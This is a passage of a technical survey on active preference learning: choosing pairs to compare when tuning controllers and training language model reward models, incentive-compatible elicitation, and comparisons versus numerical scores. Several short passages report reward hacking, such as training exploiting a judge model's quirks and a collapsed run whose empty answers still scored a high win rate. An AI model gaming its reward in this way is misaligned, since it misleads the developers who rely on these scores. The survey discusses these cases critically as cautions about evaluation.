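Sometimes the learner can only use existing options, such as summaries that people have already written. Replacing each ideal option with the nearest real one might change the direction that the pair tests, so Nadagouda and colleagues instead rank real pairs by how much information they are likely to lose compared with the ideal pair. They then calculate the exact information gain only for a shortlist. With many features, they use a ranking that takes less computation, based on how far each pair's midpoint and direction are from the ideal.

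This shortlist worked as well as scoring every pair and took less time, both in simulations with ten features and on one person's recorded choices between summaries of Reddit posts. A learner that could construct any pair also tuned a simulated wheeled robot more accurately than one that chose from a pool or at random. The main reason for the new choice model is the assumption that people are less reliable when options are far apart, which none of these experiments directly tested.

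### Tuning a controller with 40 comparisons

El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, choose which pairs to ask about to learn the objective of a predictive controller. Such a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out the first step of the plan with the lowest cost. Engineers have to choose the cost function, but they can't easily foresee how changing its parameters will affect the system. They may still be able to say which of two recorded runs is better. Both runs must start from the same state, because otherwise one may look better only because it had an easier start.

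Their first method chooses pairs of runs from a pool. If P is the estimated chance that the agent prefers the first run, the score is

(0.5 − |P − 0.5|) × (distance from the nearest pair already asked about + distance between the two runs).

The first factor is highest when the learner can't predict the answer. On its own, it would have the same weakness as volume removal, since the answer always looks hard to predict when two runs are nearly identical. The distance between the runs corrects for this, and the other distance discourages repeated questions. The method worked best with both distances.

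The second method constructs each pair by picking a starting state far from the earlier ones and running the system twice from there, once with the latest learned controller and once with a random controller from a growing collection. It then gets a judgment of which run is better, retrains, and adds the new controller to the collection.

They tested both methods on a simulation of three masses connected by springs, with forces acting on the outer two. They generated the answers with a formula that ranked runs by how soon the masses settled and broke ties in favor of the smaller maximum force. Each method began with the same 20 random comparisons and chose 20 more. Both produced better controllers than adding 20 more random comparisons did.

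They also roughly matched a controller trained on 300 comparisons, as this test on 200 starting states shows:

| Controller | Comparisons | Average steps to settle | Most steps to settle | Preferred to the 300-comparison controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen from a pool | 40 | 8.5 | 13 | 101 of 200 |
| Constructed pairs | 40 | 9.6 | 19 | 98 of 200 |
| All available pairs | 300 | 8.9 | 17 | not applicable |

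The tie-break decided 61 of the second method's 98 wins. In those, the masses settled equally fast and the second method used less force.

The figure of 40 leaves out questions that a learner would normally have to ask. In each round, El Hasnaouy and colleagues trained two versions of the controller and kept the one whose longest settling time in ten test runs was shorter. A learner wouldn't normally have this measurement, so it would have to ask the agent to compare the two versions. The result also comes from a single simulated system with a perfectly consistent agent.

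### When the agent gains by misreporting

An agent may answer strategically if it knows how its answers affect later questions and it gains more from some questions than from others. This is a practical problem in economics experiments, where researchers explain the procedure to participants and usually pay them according to one of their choices. Someone teaching a household robot has little reason to lie, because they will have to live with how the robot behaves.

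*Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) shows how a halving search can go wrong. Suppose a lottery pays either $8 or nothing, and a participant finds it exactly as good as $3 for certain. To find this value, the learner asks the participant to choose between the lottery and certain sums from $1 to $7, and will pay out one of the choices at random.

An honest participant gets offers of $4, $2 and $3, and chooses the $4, the lottery and the $3. A participant who pretends to value the lottery at $5 turns down the $4, then gets offers of $6 and $5 and accepts both. The honest choices are worth $4, $3 and $3, while the dishonest ones are worth $3, $6 and $5. Paying out only the last choice wouldn't remove the incentive to lie here, since lying would still raise the payout from $3 to $5.

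Echenique and Prasad solve this by changing the payment. At the end of the search, the participant receives the estimated sum with a probability that falls as the estimate rises, and otherwise plays the lottery. Participants still gain by exaggerating slightly, but exaggerating more makes the payment too unlikely. A participant whose true value is one of the possible sums will report the next sum up, which the learner can correct for. As in an ordinary halving search, the number of questions grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed error.

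However, the incentives become very weak. With 100 possible sums, the proof requires the probability for each sum to be less than 1/200 of the probability for the sum below it. Most participants would almost certainly play the lottery whatever they said, so they would have little reason to think carefully about their answers.

For more general objectives, Echenique and Prasad pay out the last choice but fix the list of options in advance. Each option is the favourite of an agent with one particular objective. For the courier, these could be routes for which

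time saved² + money saved² = 1.

A courier who puts a weight of 0.7 on time and 0.3 on money prefers the route that saves 0.92 units of time and 0.39 units of money, and couriers with other weights prefer other points on this curve. The learner asks the courier to choose between the first two routes, then between the winner and the third, and so on to the end of the list. The courier then receives the final winner. Because the list never changes, a lie can't lead to better offers and can only replace a good route with a worse one.

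Finding the courier's weight to within 0.01 by comparing candidates from a list takes about 50 candidates and 49 comparisons, while a halving search needs six comparisons. With five unknown weights and ten candidate values for each, the list would have 100,000 options.

Echenique and Prasad have a faster method for learning how likely an agent thinks each of n possible events is. The agent chooses between bets that pay different amounts depending on what happens. With high probability, lying can't raise the agent's payoff by more than a small amount τ, and the number of questions is on the order of

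n^(3/2) × log n × max(log(n/ε), log(1/τ)).

Improving the accuracy is therefore cheap, while doubling the number of events roughly triples the number of questions.

The model assumes that honest agents never make mistakes. A single mistake by the courier during the search through the fixed list could permanently eliminate the best route, and the courier would then be rewarded with a worse one.

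## How far chosen comparisons cut labelling for language models

Developers train language models on up to millions of comparisons, each labelled with a judge's answer, so choosing more informative comparisons could save a lot of labelling. The language model writes the texts to be compared. If it writes 16 answers to a prompt, the learner can choose among 120 pairs, and it can also choose which prompts to use. But the estimated objective is a neural network with billions of parameters, so the learner can't keep a thousand sampled versions of it, as it could when the objective was just a few feature weights.

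A model's answers also change during training, and comparisons between its early answers give little information about the better ones it writes later. Offline training collects all its comparisons on answers from the starting model, while online training keeps collecting new ones on the current model's answers.

### Estimating a neural network's uncertainty

The usual shortcut is an ensemble. Developers attach many small networks, called heads, to one large shared network, and each head scores every answer separately. The heads start with different random parameters, and training brings them into agreement about answers similar to those in the data. The learner treats any remaining disagreement as uncertainty.

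Suppose four heads predict a 10%, 20%, 80% and 90% chance that answer A beats answer B. The average is 50% and the variance is 0.125. If all four predict 50%, the average is the same but the variance is zero. A label is more useful in the first case, because the predictions differ.

The heads must not converge before there is enough data. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) penalises each of its 20 heads for moving away from its random starting point, and relaxes this penalty over time. It also keeps each head's scores centred near zero, because a constant added to one head's scores would look like disagreement with the others. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 heads and adds the output of a fixed random network to each. These additions make its nine-billion-parameter reward model less than 5% larger.

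*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several methods and finds that the best one depends on the case. It assesses the uncertainty estimates, not the language models that developers could train with them.

### Measured and projected savings

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts. The model generated 16 answers to each prompt, and the learner selected the pair whose predicted choice probability varied most across the heads. In one prompt, the task was to classify a comment about water intake as positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the one with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." They updated the reward model and the language model after every 64 labels.

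They measured how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched offline training with 200,000.

Choosing pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold saving in labels. Asghari and colleagues also ran online training with random pairs, which already did much better than offline training. Both online versions added a small positive number to each training signal, which prevented a known problem where performance collapses after a number of updates. The saving therefore combines online training, this fix and the choice of pairs. The fairest test of selection compares the two online versions, since the researchers tuned every version by trial and error. Selection improved results in that comparison, but they report the label saving only for all three changes together.

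They also project a thousandfold saving, with 1 million labels matching 1 billion offline, although they collected neither number. They fitted each method's results to the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants, and then extended both curves. Under this formula, the number of labels that offline training needs is proportional to a power of the number that the new method needs. Starting from 20,000 against 200,000, the projection implies a power of about 2.2. If the power were 1.8, the saving at 1 million labels would be about 230-fold. The offline curve extends to 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used, so a small error in its shape matters a great deal.

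A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, rather than people, supplied all the labels during the experiment and also judged the final win rates. Google had trained this model on real people's choices. It turned its scores into choices using the logistic formula, the same formula the learner assumed. Real people's choices may not fit that formula as well. And if training exploited a quirk of the reward model, the measured win rate would rise even if people liked the answers less.

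### Large gaps and close calls

Melikidze and colleagues used a wider pool of answers. Thirty open-weight models, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, each answered about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, the learner picked two of the 30 answers. A large Qwen model scored both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the answer with the higher average was labelled the preferred one. The researchers then used the comparisons to tune an eight-billion-parameter language model by direct preference optimization and, separately, to train a reward model.

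The two new rules are designed to pick pairs in which one answer is probably much better than the other. Double reversed Thompson sampling draws a plausible score for every answer and takes the answer with the highest, then draws new scores and takes the answer with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap between the top of one answer's uncertainty range and the bottom of the other's. The table gives the improvement over the starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

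| How the pair is chosen | Answers judged per prompt | Gain, language model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers that are both likely to be best | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
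| Large Qwen model against small Qwen model | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Between 5,000 and 10,000 pairs chosen by the new rules produced a better language model than 60,000 random pairs. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match the results from the full dataset. Looking for the two best answers did worse than picking pairs at random, because the learner often paired two excellent answers and the language model could learn little from the difference between them.

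The last row complicates the case for active learning. Its rule requires no labelling, because it always treats the answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters as better than the answer from one with 0.6 billion. It produced the best language model and the worst reward model. A strong contrast between two answers can evidently improve a language model even when the learner gets little information about anyone's preferences.

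Random pairs also did much better with IPO, an alternative to direct preference optimization. They gave a gain of 0.123, but only with a large dataset.

The tuning favoured the uncertainty-based rules. Melikidze and colleagues tried 12 combinations of settings for each and chose the best using benchmark results, while random selection has no settings to tune. When they repeated the experiment with five random seeds, the language model gains for the two new rules averaged 0.114 and 0.101, still more than twice the gain from random pairs. The reward model gains averaged 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 from the single run with random pairs. The learner also started from a reward model that another team had trained, and the label count excludes the labels used to train that model.

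**Asking about close calls.** Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, want a reward model that predicts the winner of every pair in a pool. For this purpose they favour pairs whose winner is still in doubt. They assume a linear objective with weights w and describe each pair by its vector of feature differences, x. The learner decides what share of its questions, λ_x, to spend on each pair. In the ideal design, these shares minimise the largest value, over all pairs, of

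√(xᵀH⁻¹x) / |wᵀx|.

H is the sum of λ_x × p_x(1 − p_x) × xxᵀ over all pairs, where p_x is the chance that the agent picks the first option. The numerator measures how uncertain the learner will be about the pair's utility difference, and the denominator is the true size of that difference.

Many standard designs choose which pair to label using only the margin of error. Suppose the learner estimates one utility difference as 2 ± 1 and another as 0.1 ± 0.3. These designs would choose the first pair because its margin of error is larger. But the whole range of that estimate is above zero, so it's already clear which option is preferred. Zhao and Jun would choose the second pair, where either option could still be the preferred one.

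Since the learner doesn't know w, it works in rounds, using its latest estimate and setting aside pairs once their winners are clear. Zhao and Jun also give a simpler rule, which asks about the pair with the highest value of

margin of error − size of the estimated difference.

This is −1 for the first pair above and 0.2 for the second.

Their guarantee is instance-dependent, meaning the number of questions depends on the utility differences in the actual problem. A worst-case guarantee has to cover the hardest problem of a given size, even if most real problems are easier. Suppose there are d pairs and each depends on a different weight. The utility difference is 1 in every pair except the last, where it is a small number ε. Under a standard rule, the learner keeps asking about all the pairs until it settles the last one, which takes on the order of d/ε² questions. Under the simpler rule,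 it stops asking about the easy pairs early and needs on the order of d + 1/ε² questions. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 questions against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

A learner that scores questions by regret could save even more by leaving the near tie unsettled.

Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on human choices from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. They trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen two-billion-parameter Gemma model, adding 50 labels at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, reward models trained on the rule's selections predicted new choices more accurately than those trained on comparisons selected at random or by four other rules. Zhao and Jun also used the reward models to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts, then judged the picks with two larger reward models. The simpler rule usually did better than the alternatives,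 but some differences were within the margin of error. The researchers didn't use the reward models to train a language model.

### Choosing the prompts

A learner can also save labels by skipping prompts from which the model would learn little. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) generate five answers to each prompt and use an existing reward model to predict the chance p that each answer would beat each of the others. The preference variance of the prompt is the average of (p − 1/2)² over these pairs. A prompt such as "Are you an AI assistant?" produces nearly identical answers and a variance close to zero. A request for help with hacking might produce both refusals and harmful instructions, which would push the variance towards its maximum of 0.25. Preference variance measures how much the answers to a prompt differ in quality,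 whereas Asghari and colleagues measure how much the heads disagree about one pair.

Guo and colleagues prove that, in direct preference optimization, the size of the training update from a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance. Reducing the variance to an eighth halves this limit. A prompt with low variance therefore can't produce a large update, though high variance doesn't guarantee one. In practice the limit also depends on the reward model's errors and on how far the language model has changed since it generated the answers.

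In tests with two language models and two sets of prompts, training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points compared with training on a random half. An existing reward model chose the winning and losing answers.

Their most striking result comes from UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 60,000 prompts. Training on the top tenth gave an unadjusted win rate of 37.0%, while training on everything peaked at 36.5%. But they didn't train on a random tenth, which might have done just as well. They also describe the labels as human, but Melikidze and colleagues point out that UltraFeedback's labels are synthetic.

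### When random pairs do as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from active selection in online training. It tested direct preference optimization on four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The selection rule first chose the prompts for which the model was least certain what to write, then the pairs of responses whose scores, as implied by the language model itself, differed most. Several reward models and members of the GPT-5 family acted as judges.

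With a strong reward model as judge, the smallest language model reached a win rate of 61% on harmlessness whether its training pairs were chosen actively or at random. With GPT-5 mini as judge, its win rate was 85% with random pairs and 66% with actively chosen ones. Active selection also lengthened each cycle of labelling and training from 9 seconds to 181. That delay might be worthwhile if a doctor has to write each label, but it is harder to justify if another model can supply one almost instantly.

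Selection did help when training was prone to collapse. In one harmlessness test on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with random pairs, because some runs collapsed, but held steady with chosen pairs. These failures may not show up in the win rate. In one run with this model, all 16 sampled answers were empty after 500 steps, yet the win rate was above 70% according to the reward model that had supplied the labels. Asghari and colleagues' results call for similar caution, because their simulated judge also supplied both the labels and the final scores.

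Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, so their result doesn't rule out savings from other rules. Their rule used no ensemble or separate reward model, and Asghari and colleagues also got weaker results when they updated the language model without a reward model. In Oh and colleagues' study, the answers in each pair also came from a single language model, which may have left little contrast between them. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted their pool of 30 models to the 15 largest, performance fell substantially, while a mix of the five largest and five smallest did about as well as all 30.

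### Better reward models don't always give better language models

Many selection rules aim to make the reward model more accurate, but a developer usually wants a better language model. In the experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, choosing the most uncertain comparisons produced a slightly better reward model than random selection did, but a worse language model.

Zhao and Jun met the same problem when they chose a judge. A reward model from the Skywork series scored 0.839 on a standard benchmark, compared with 0.744 for the Qwen judge. Yet in early experiments, labels based on Skywork's scores produced significantly worse language models, so Zhao and Jun chose Qwen. They leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the final language model. Their experiment gives the most direct evidence that selecting comparisons helps predict real people's choices, but it doesn't show how many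 labels the same rule would save in training a chatbot.

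## Comparisons against numerical scores and observed rewards

A value query seems to give the learner everything a comparison query does, and more. If the courier scores one route 1.7 and another 1.5, the learner knows which route the courier prefers and by how much. A learner told only that the courier prefers the first route can't recover the scores. By the data processing inequality from information theory, no calculation on a set of data can add information to it, so turning scores into comparisons can only lose information.

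This argument holds for a meter or a simulator, but it holds for people only if they compare two things by scoring each one in their head and picking the higher score. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people do this. Each of its seven tasks used 100 workers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each worker was randomly assigned a version that asked for numbers or one that asked which of two items had the higher number.

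The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, and counted how often each version put a pair in the wrong order. A tie counted as half an error. Taglines and search results have no correct order, so the error for those two tasks is how often workers disagreed.

| Task | Error with comparisons / scores, 2014 | Error with comparisons / scores, 2015 | Median time with comparisons / scores, 2015 |
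|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 316 s / 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s |
| Product taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s |
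| Relevance of search results | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s |

The table has two sets of errors because Shah and colleagues reported the seven tasks again, with different figures, in their 2015 paper on comparison graphs. The most striking result of 2014 was an error of 46% for distance scores against 17% for comparisons. In 2015 those figures were 20% and 17%, while the result for circles barely changed. Some entries in the earlier table may have been in the wrong place, since the first paper lists 144 seconds as the time for comparing spelling counts and the second lists it as the time for scoring distances.

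A worker who overestimates every circle by half still puts the circles in the right order, so a steady bias can't explain the extra errors. They must come from a standard that drifts between answers, or from rounding, which produces ties. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare by scoring first. Steady biases also cause problems when the learner pools scores from several people, because some people consistently score more generously than others.

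Workers finished the comparison version sooner in all seven tasks, in both papers. However, these times are for whole tasks, and ten photographs need ten scores but make only five separate pairs. If each item appeared in just one pair, a comparison took about as long as a score.

The experiment also provides less evidence about preferences than about facts, because five of the tasks have correct answers and only two depend on taste. In those two, the gap was never more than five percentage points, and for taglines the two papers differ on which version did better.

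### How noisy a score can be

Even if comparisons contain fewer errors, each one still returns a single bit. Shah and colleagues therefore ask which kind of answer gives better estimates of the items' qualities. Suppose there are d items and n answers, spread evenly over the items or over all the pairs. A score is the true quality plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation s₁. A comparison follows Thurstone's model, with noise of standard deviation s₂ on the difference between the two items. In the worst case, the best possible method has an average squared error per item of

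d × s₁² / n

with scores, and with comparisons an error between

0.0008 × κ × d × s₂² / n and (5/κ²) × d × s₂² / n.

Here κ = Φ(2B/s₂) × (1 − Φ(2B/s₂)), where B is the largest quality an item can have. The value of κ is at most 1/4 and shrinks as the items get further apart relative to the noise.

Both errors grow in proportion to d and fall in proportion to n. Collecting more answers or adding more items therefore doesn't change which method is more accurate, which depends only on the noise in one answer and the spread of the items. A small pilot is enough to choose between the methods before running a large survey. Shah and colleagues suggest asking a few questions of each kind with known answers and measuring the noise.

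The theorem's constants are too loose to locate the dividing line. In the most favourable case, with κ = 1/4, a score must be at least nine times as noisy as a comparison for the theorem to guarantee that comparisons do better, and less than about a seventieth as noisy for it to guarantee that scores do better. If B equals s₂, the first threshold rises to about 100 times. Real tasks almost certainly fall between the two thresholds.

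Suppose the learner could either measure the difference in value between two items, with some Gaussian noise, or be told only whether that noisy difference is positive. The two can be compared by their Fisher information, which limits how precise an estimate can be. If the items are equally good, the yes-or-no answer carries 2/π, or 64%, of the information in the measurement. This falls to 13% if the items are two standard deviations of the noise apart, and to 1.5% at three. A comparison therefore keeps most of the information when the options are close, but when they are very unequal it shows which is better and almost nothing about the size of the gap.

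Shah and colleagues also estimated the qualities themselves on three of the tasks. They repeatedly drew five workers from each group, fitted the matching model, and rescaled the results to run from −1 to 1. For distances, the mean squared error was 0.17 with comparisons and 0.33 with scores. For piano notes, it was 0.44 with comparisons and 0.51 with scores. Scores had a slightly lower error for spelling mistakes, at 0.350 against 0.358, but comparisons gave a better ranking in all three tasks.

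For distance, though, the ranking based on scores had a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.085 with the true one, which means about 46% of pairs were in the wrong order. This is hard to reconcile with the 20% error for single workers in the 2015 paper, which repeats the same correlation. A few wild guesses may have dominated the average of five workers.

### Trade-offs that comparisons on single prompts miss

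Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that language model developers should still ask for numbers because of the kind of information they provide, not because of noise. Labellers usually compare two responses to the same prompt, but the developers have to choose a whole model, which will be better than the alternatives on some prompts and worse on others.

Their proof needs only two models and two prompts. Model A gives the better answer to a medical question, and model B writes the better email. Suppose one developer values A's advantage at 100 and B's at 1, and therefore prefers A overall. A second developer values A's advantage at 1 and B's at 2, and therefore prefers B overall. When asked about each prompt separately, both developers prefer A on the medical question and B on the email. An algorithm given only these answers has the same data for both developers,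 even if the questions are repeated, so it must return the same model to both, and one of them gets the wrong model.

Training involves trade-offs between examples. In one run of direct preference optimization, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples and found that the fit to 27 of them got worse while the average fit improved.

The theorem rules out relying on comparisons between answers to a single prompt, a narrower case than the paper's subtitle, *Why Alignment Needs Cardinal Human Feedback*, suggests. The two developers would answer other comparison queries differently, such as which of the two improvements matters more or which model they would rather have. "Would you give up $5 to get the better answer?" is also a comparison query, and repeating it with different sums would reveal how much the improvement is worth to each developer. But comparing whole models is laborious,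 and Whitfill and Slocum think a labeller might need weeks to decide between two chatbots.

The proof also assumes that answers contain no errors, but a learner can sometimes infer the strength of a preference from how often the agent errs. Whitfill and Slocum reply that people would almost always prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice. Both rates are close to 100%, so the logistic model treats the two improvements as equally important. This loss of information on lopsided pairs is again a strong objection when the responses differ clearly. Their other objection, that most datasets contain each pair only once, is weaker because a reward model can combine information from similar pairs.

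**Asking what an improvement is worth.** Their alternative is to ask labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. If w is the stated sum for replacing response y with y′ on prompt x, the learner fits a reward function r by minimising the sum of

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)².

With enough data, maximising this reward finds the best available model. The proof assumes that the developer's preferences over models satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and that an extra dollar is always worth the same. The payments don't show whether one prompt's responses are better overall than another's, but this doesn't affect which model is best, because every model has to answer every prompt.

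Five labellers stated sums of money for over 25,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset, but never paid them. Their impression, which was not based on timing, was that adding a sum took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing alone. To put the labellers on one scale, Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's sums by their standard deviation.

They argue that the distribution of the sums contradicts the Bradley-Terry model because it is more peaked than a logistic distribution. This doesn't follow, because the model assumes logistic noise only in repeated answers about one pair. It doesn't restrict how utility differences are distributed across pairs.

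The best evidence comes from a small experiment in which the right answer could be checked. The two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which model they preferred overall. They also gave choices and sums for each prompt. Training on the sums favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on the choices.

The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. The sums led to an acceptable model in 44 of them and the choices in 16. These counts overlap because some labellers liked both models equally. The seven-point difference therefore comes entirely from 28 cases. With three prompts, training on the choices amounts to picking the model that wins at least two of them, and this crude rule was usually right.

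A second experiment shows a much bigger advantage, but its labels came from a reward model instead of humans. One method received the exact difference between two scores, while the other received only its sign. The first reached a 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 training steps than the second did after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum infer that sums would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many sums as comparisons. But a labeller's guess at a sum is far noisier than an exact score, so this result is closer to an upper limit on the advantage.

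When they trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the human sums, the benefit was small. On new pairs, the model favoured the better response 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% after training on choices. Weighting each pair by its stated sum widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%, as expected, since the method concentrates on the pairs people care about most. On purely stylistic differences, the model trained on sums did worse, at 56% against 67%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares responses with GPT-4's, the win rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%.

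These results conflict less with Shah and colleagues' findings than they seem to, because workers in that study scored one item at a time, while a payment question shows both responses and asks how much better one is. The learner therefore gets a rough number as well as the comparison. If asking for the number really adds only 10% to the time, a developer who has to balance very different prompts has good reason to do it.

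### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared scores and choices with four other kinds of answer. They used ten simulated environments, mostly walking robots and motorway driving, and generated all the feedback from a known reward function:

- ratings of a short stretch of behaviour from 1 to 10
- comparisons between two stretches
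- demonstrations of good behaviour
- corrections, which replace a stretch with a better one
- descriptions, which give one average reward to a whole cluster of similar situations and actions
- comparisons between two such clusters.

Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model on about 10,000 examples of each kind of feedback and used each model to train a controller. In every environment, at least one other kind of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons. Descriptions and cluster comparisons generally did best, although demonstrations did best for a swimming robot. When they added noise, the reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons both lost more accuracy than the one trained on descriptions.

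This experiment can't show whether people should rate or compare. Metz and colleagues added noise of a similar size to the underlying rewards and derived both ratings and comparisons from the result, so their simulated people score first and compare afterwards, an assumption that the behavior of Shah and colleagues' workers contradicted. The simulated comparisons also left out pairs with very similar rewards, and nobody knows how accurately a person could describe the average reward of a cluster.

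One result that depends less on these assumptions is that the match between a learned reward function and the true one was a poor guide to how well the resulting controller performed. On a simulated humanoid, reward models with a fairly low correlation to the true reward produced near-expert controllers, while on a four-legged robot, models with a high correlation produced poor ones. A learner choosing between scores and comparisons should therefore test the resulting behaviour as well as the fit to the true reward.

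### Turning comparisons into rewards

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns to act by trial and error. It carries out a sequence of actions, called a trajectory, observes a reward, and adjusts its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. If the reward exists only in someone's head, the algorithm may have to rely on comparisons. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show that it can often do so without any change to the algorithm itself. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

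They put an interface between the algorithm and the agent. The interface starts by recording one trajectory as a fixed reference, and keeps a list of all the reward functions that are still plausible. Whenever the algorithm asks for the reward of a new trajectory, the interface goes through these steps:

1. If the plausible reward functions nearly agree on how much better the new trajectory is than the reference, it returns that difference as the reward.
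2. Otherwise it asks the agent to compare the two trajectories many times, and records how often the agent prefers the new one.
3. It converts this share into a difference in reward, using the known choice curve, and returns it.
4. It removes the reward functions that don't fit the new result.

In the courier example, the reference could be the usual route. If the courier picks a new route over the usual one 73% of the time, the logistic formula gives the new route a reward of 0.1. All rewards are relative to the usual route, but subtracting the same amount from every trajectory's reward doesn't change which policy is best.

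The algorithm needs no more trial runs than it would with real rewards, provided it tolerates small errors in them. The number of comparisons is on the order of

D² / (α² × g²),

ignoring logarithms. D measures the complexity of the possible reward functions and is close to the number of features if the reward is linear. The slope α is that of the choice curve at its flattest relevant point, and g is the error in the rewards that the algorithm can tolerate. One factor of D is there because the interface has to consult the agent about only roughly D trajectories before it can predict the rest. The other comes from repeating each question often enough.

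Asking about every trajectory would take far more answers, since an algorithm may need millions of trial runs. Learning a complete reward function beforehand would require a varied set of trajectories, and collecting one can be as hard as solving the original problem.

People still have to make many comparisons. For a problem with 10 situations, 4 actions and 10 steps, in which the agent compares single actions with a logistic consistency factor of 1, Wang and colleagues' formulas imply about 100 comparisons per trial run, ignoring constants and logarithms. They conclude that learning from preferences is not much harder than learning from rewards, but that conclusion is about trial runs and algorithms, not how much work people have to do.

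An interface that converts comparisons into rewards can't recover the rewards if the agent never errs, because the agent's answers then reveal how it ranks the options but not how much it prefers one to another.

It also has to know the choice curve. Wang and colleagues describe three outcomes, where the agent prefers the first to the second 70% of the time, the second to the third 80% and the first to the third 90.3%. Under the logistic curve, their rewards are 0.847, 0 and −1.386. Another curve, with two straight sections on each side, fits the same percentages with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Now suppose one action leads to the first outcome with a probability of 0.61 and otherwise to the third, while another always leads to the second. The gamble is worth −0.02 under the logistic curve and +0.005 under the other, so the best action depends on which curve is right. (The paper prints the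 two probabilities the wrong way round, and with those the safe action is better under both curves.)

In this example, the wrong action is worse than the right one by only about 1% of the difference between the best and worst outcomes, under either curve. Because the two curves agree on every observed percentage, they can differ only a little on the gamble.

Long trajectories cause a more serious problem. If each step can earn a reward between 0 and 1, two trajectories of H steps can differ by as much as H, and the slope of the logistic curve there is

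1 / (2 + exp(H) + exp(−H)).

Going from 1 step to 10 makes this slope about 4,300 times smaller and multiplies the bound on comparisons by about 19 million, before counting any other effect of length. Wang and colleagues suspect that the number of comparisons needed really depends on the slope at the differences the learner queries, which would make the increase much smaller, but they do not prove this.

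A learner can try to avoid lopsided comparisons, where the curve is flattest. Wang and colleagues' interface compares everything with one fixed trajectory, produced by acting at random, so the comparisons become more lopsided as the policy improves. *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) instead compares a trajectory from the latest policy with one from the previous policy. The learner draws pairs of reward functions from its current belief and consults the agent only if they disagree enough, on average, about the two trajectories. The paper's guarantees still contain the same exponential constant.

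If the agent's preferences form a cycle, no reward function fits, so Wang and colleagues look for the same kind of random mixture as in Nash learning from human feedback. When the agent judges only the final result, such as how clean a kitchen is, two copies of a suitable reinforcement learning algorithm can find this mixture by competing. After each round, the copy whose result the agent prefers gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0.

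### Searching for the best option

Often each decision is a single step, such as choosing one recipe or one controller setting. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, or a duelling bandit problem if the learner tries two options at a time and finds out only which was better. Wang and colleagues credit Ailon, Karnin and Joachims with showing in 2014 how to reduce duelling bandit problems to ordinary ones.

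If similar settings give similar results, the learner can again use a Gaussian process. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, study this case with logistic answers. They measure regret, the total amount by which the options tried fall short of the best one. After T comparisons it is at most on the order of

√(Γ(T) × T),

where Γ(T) is the most that T observations could reveal about the function. For common kernels, this means that the number of comparisons needed to find a nearly optimal option grows at the same rate as the number of numerical measurements. The result is about rates, so comparisons could still need several times as many questions.

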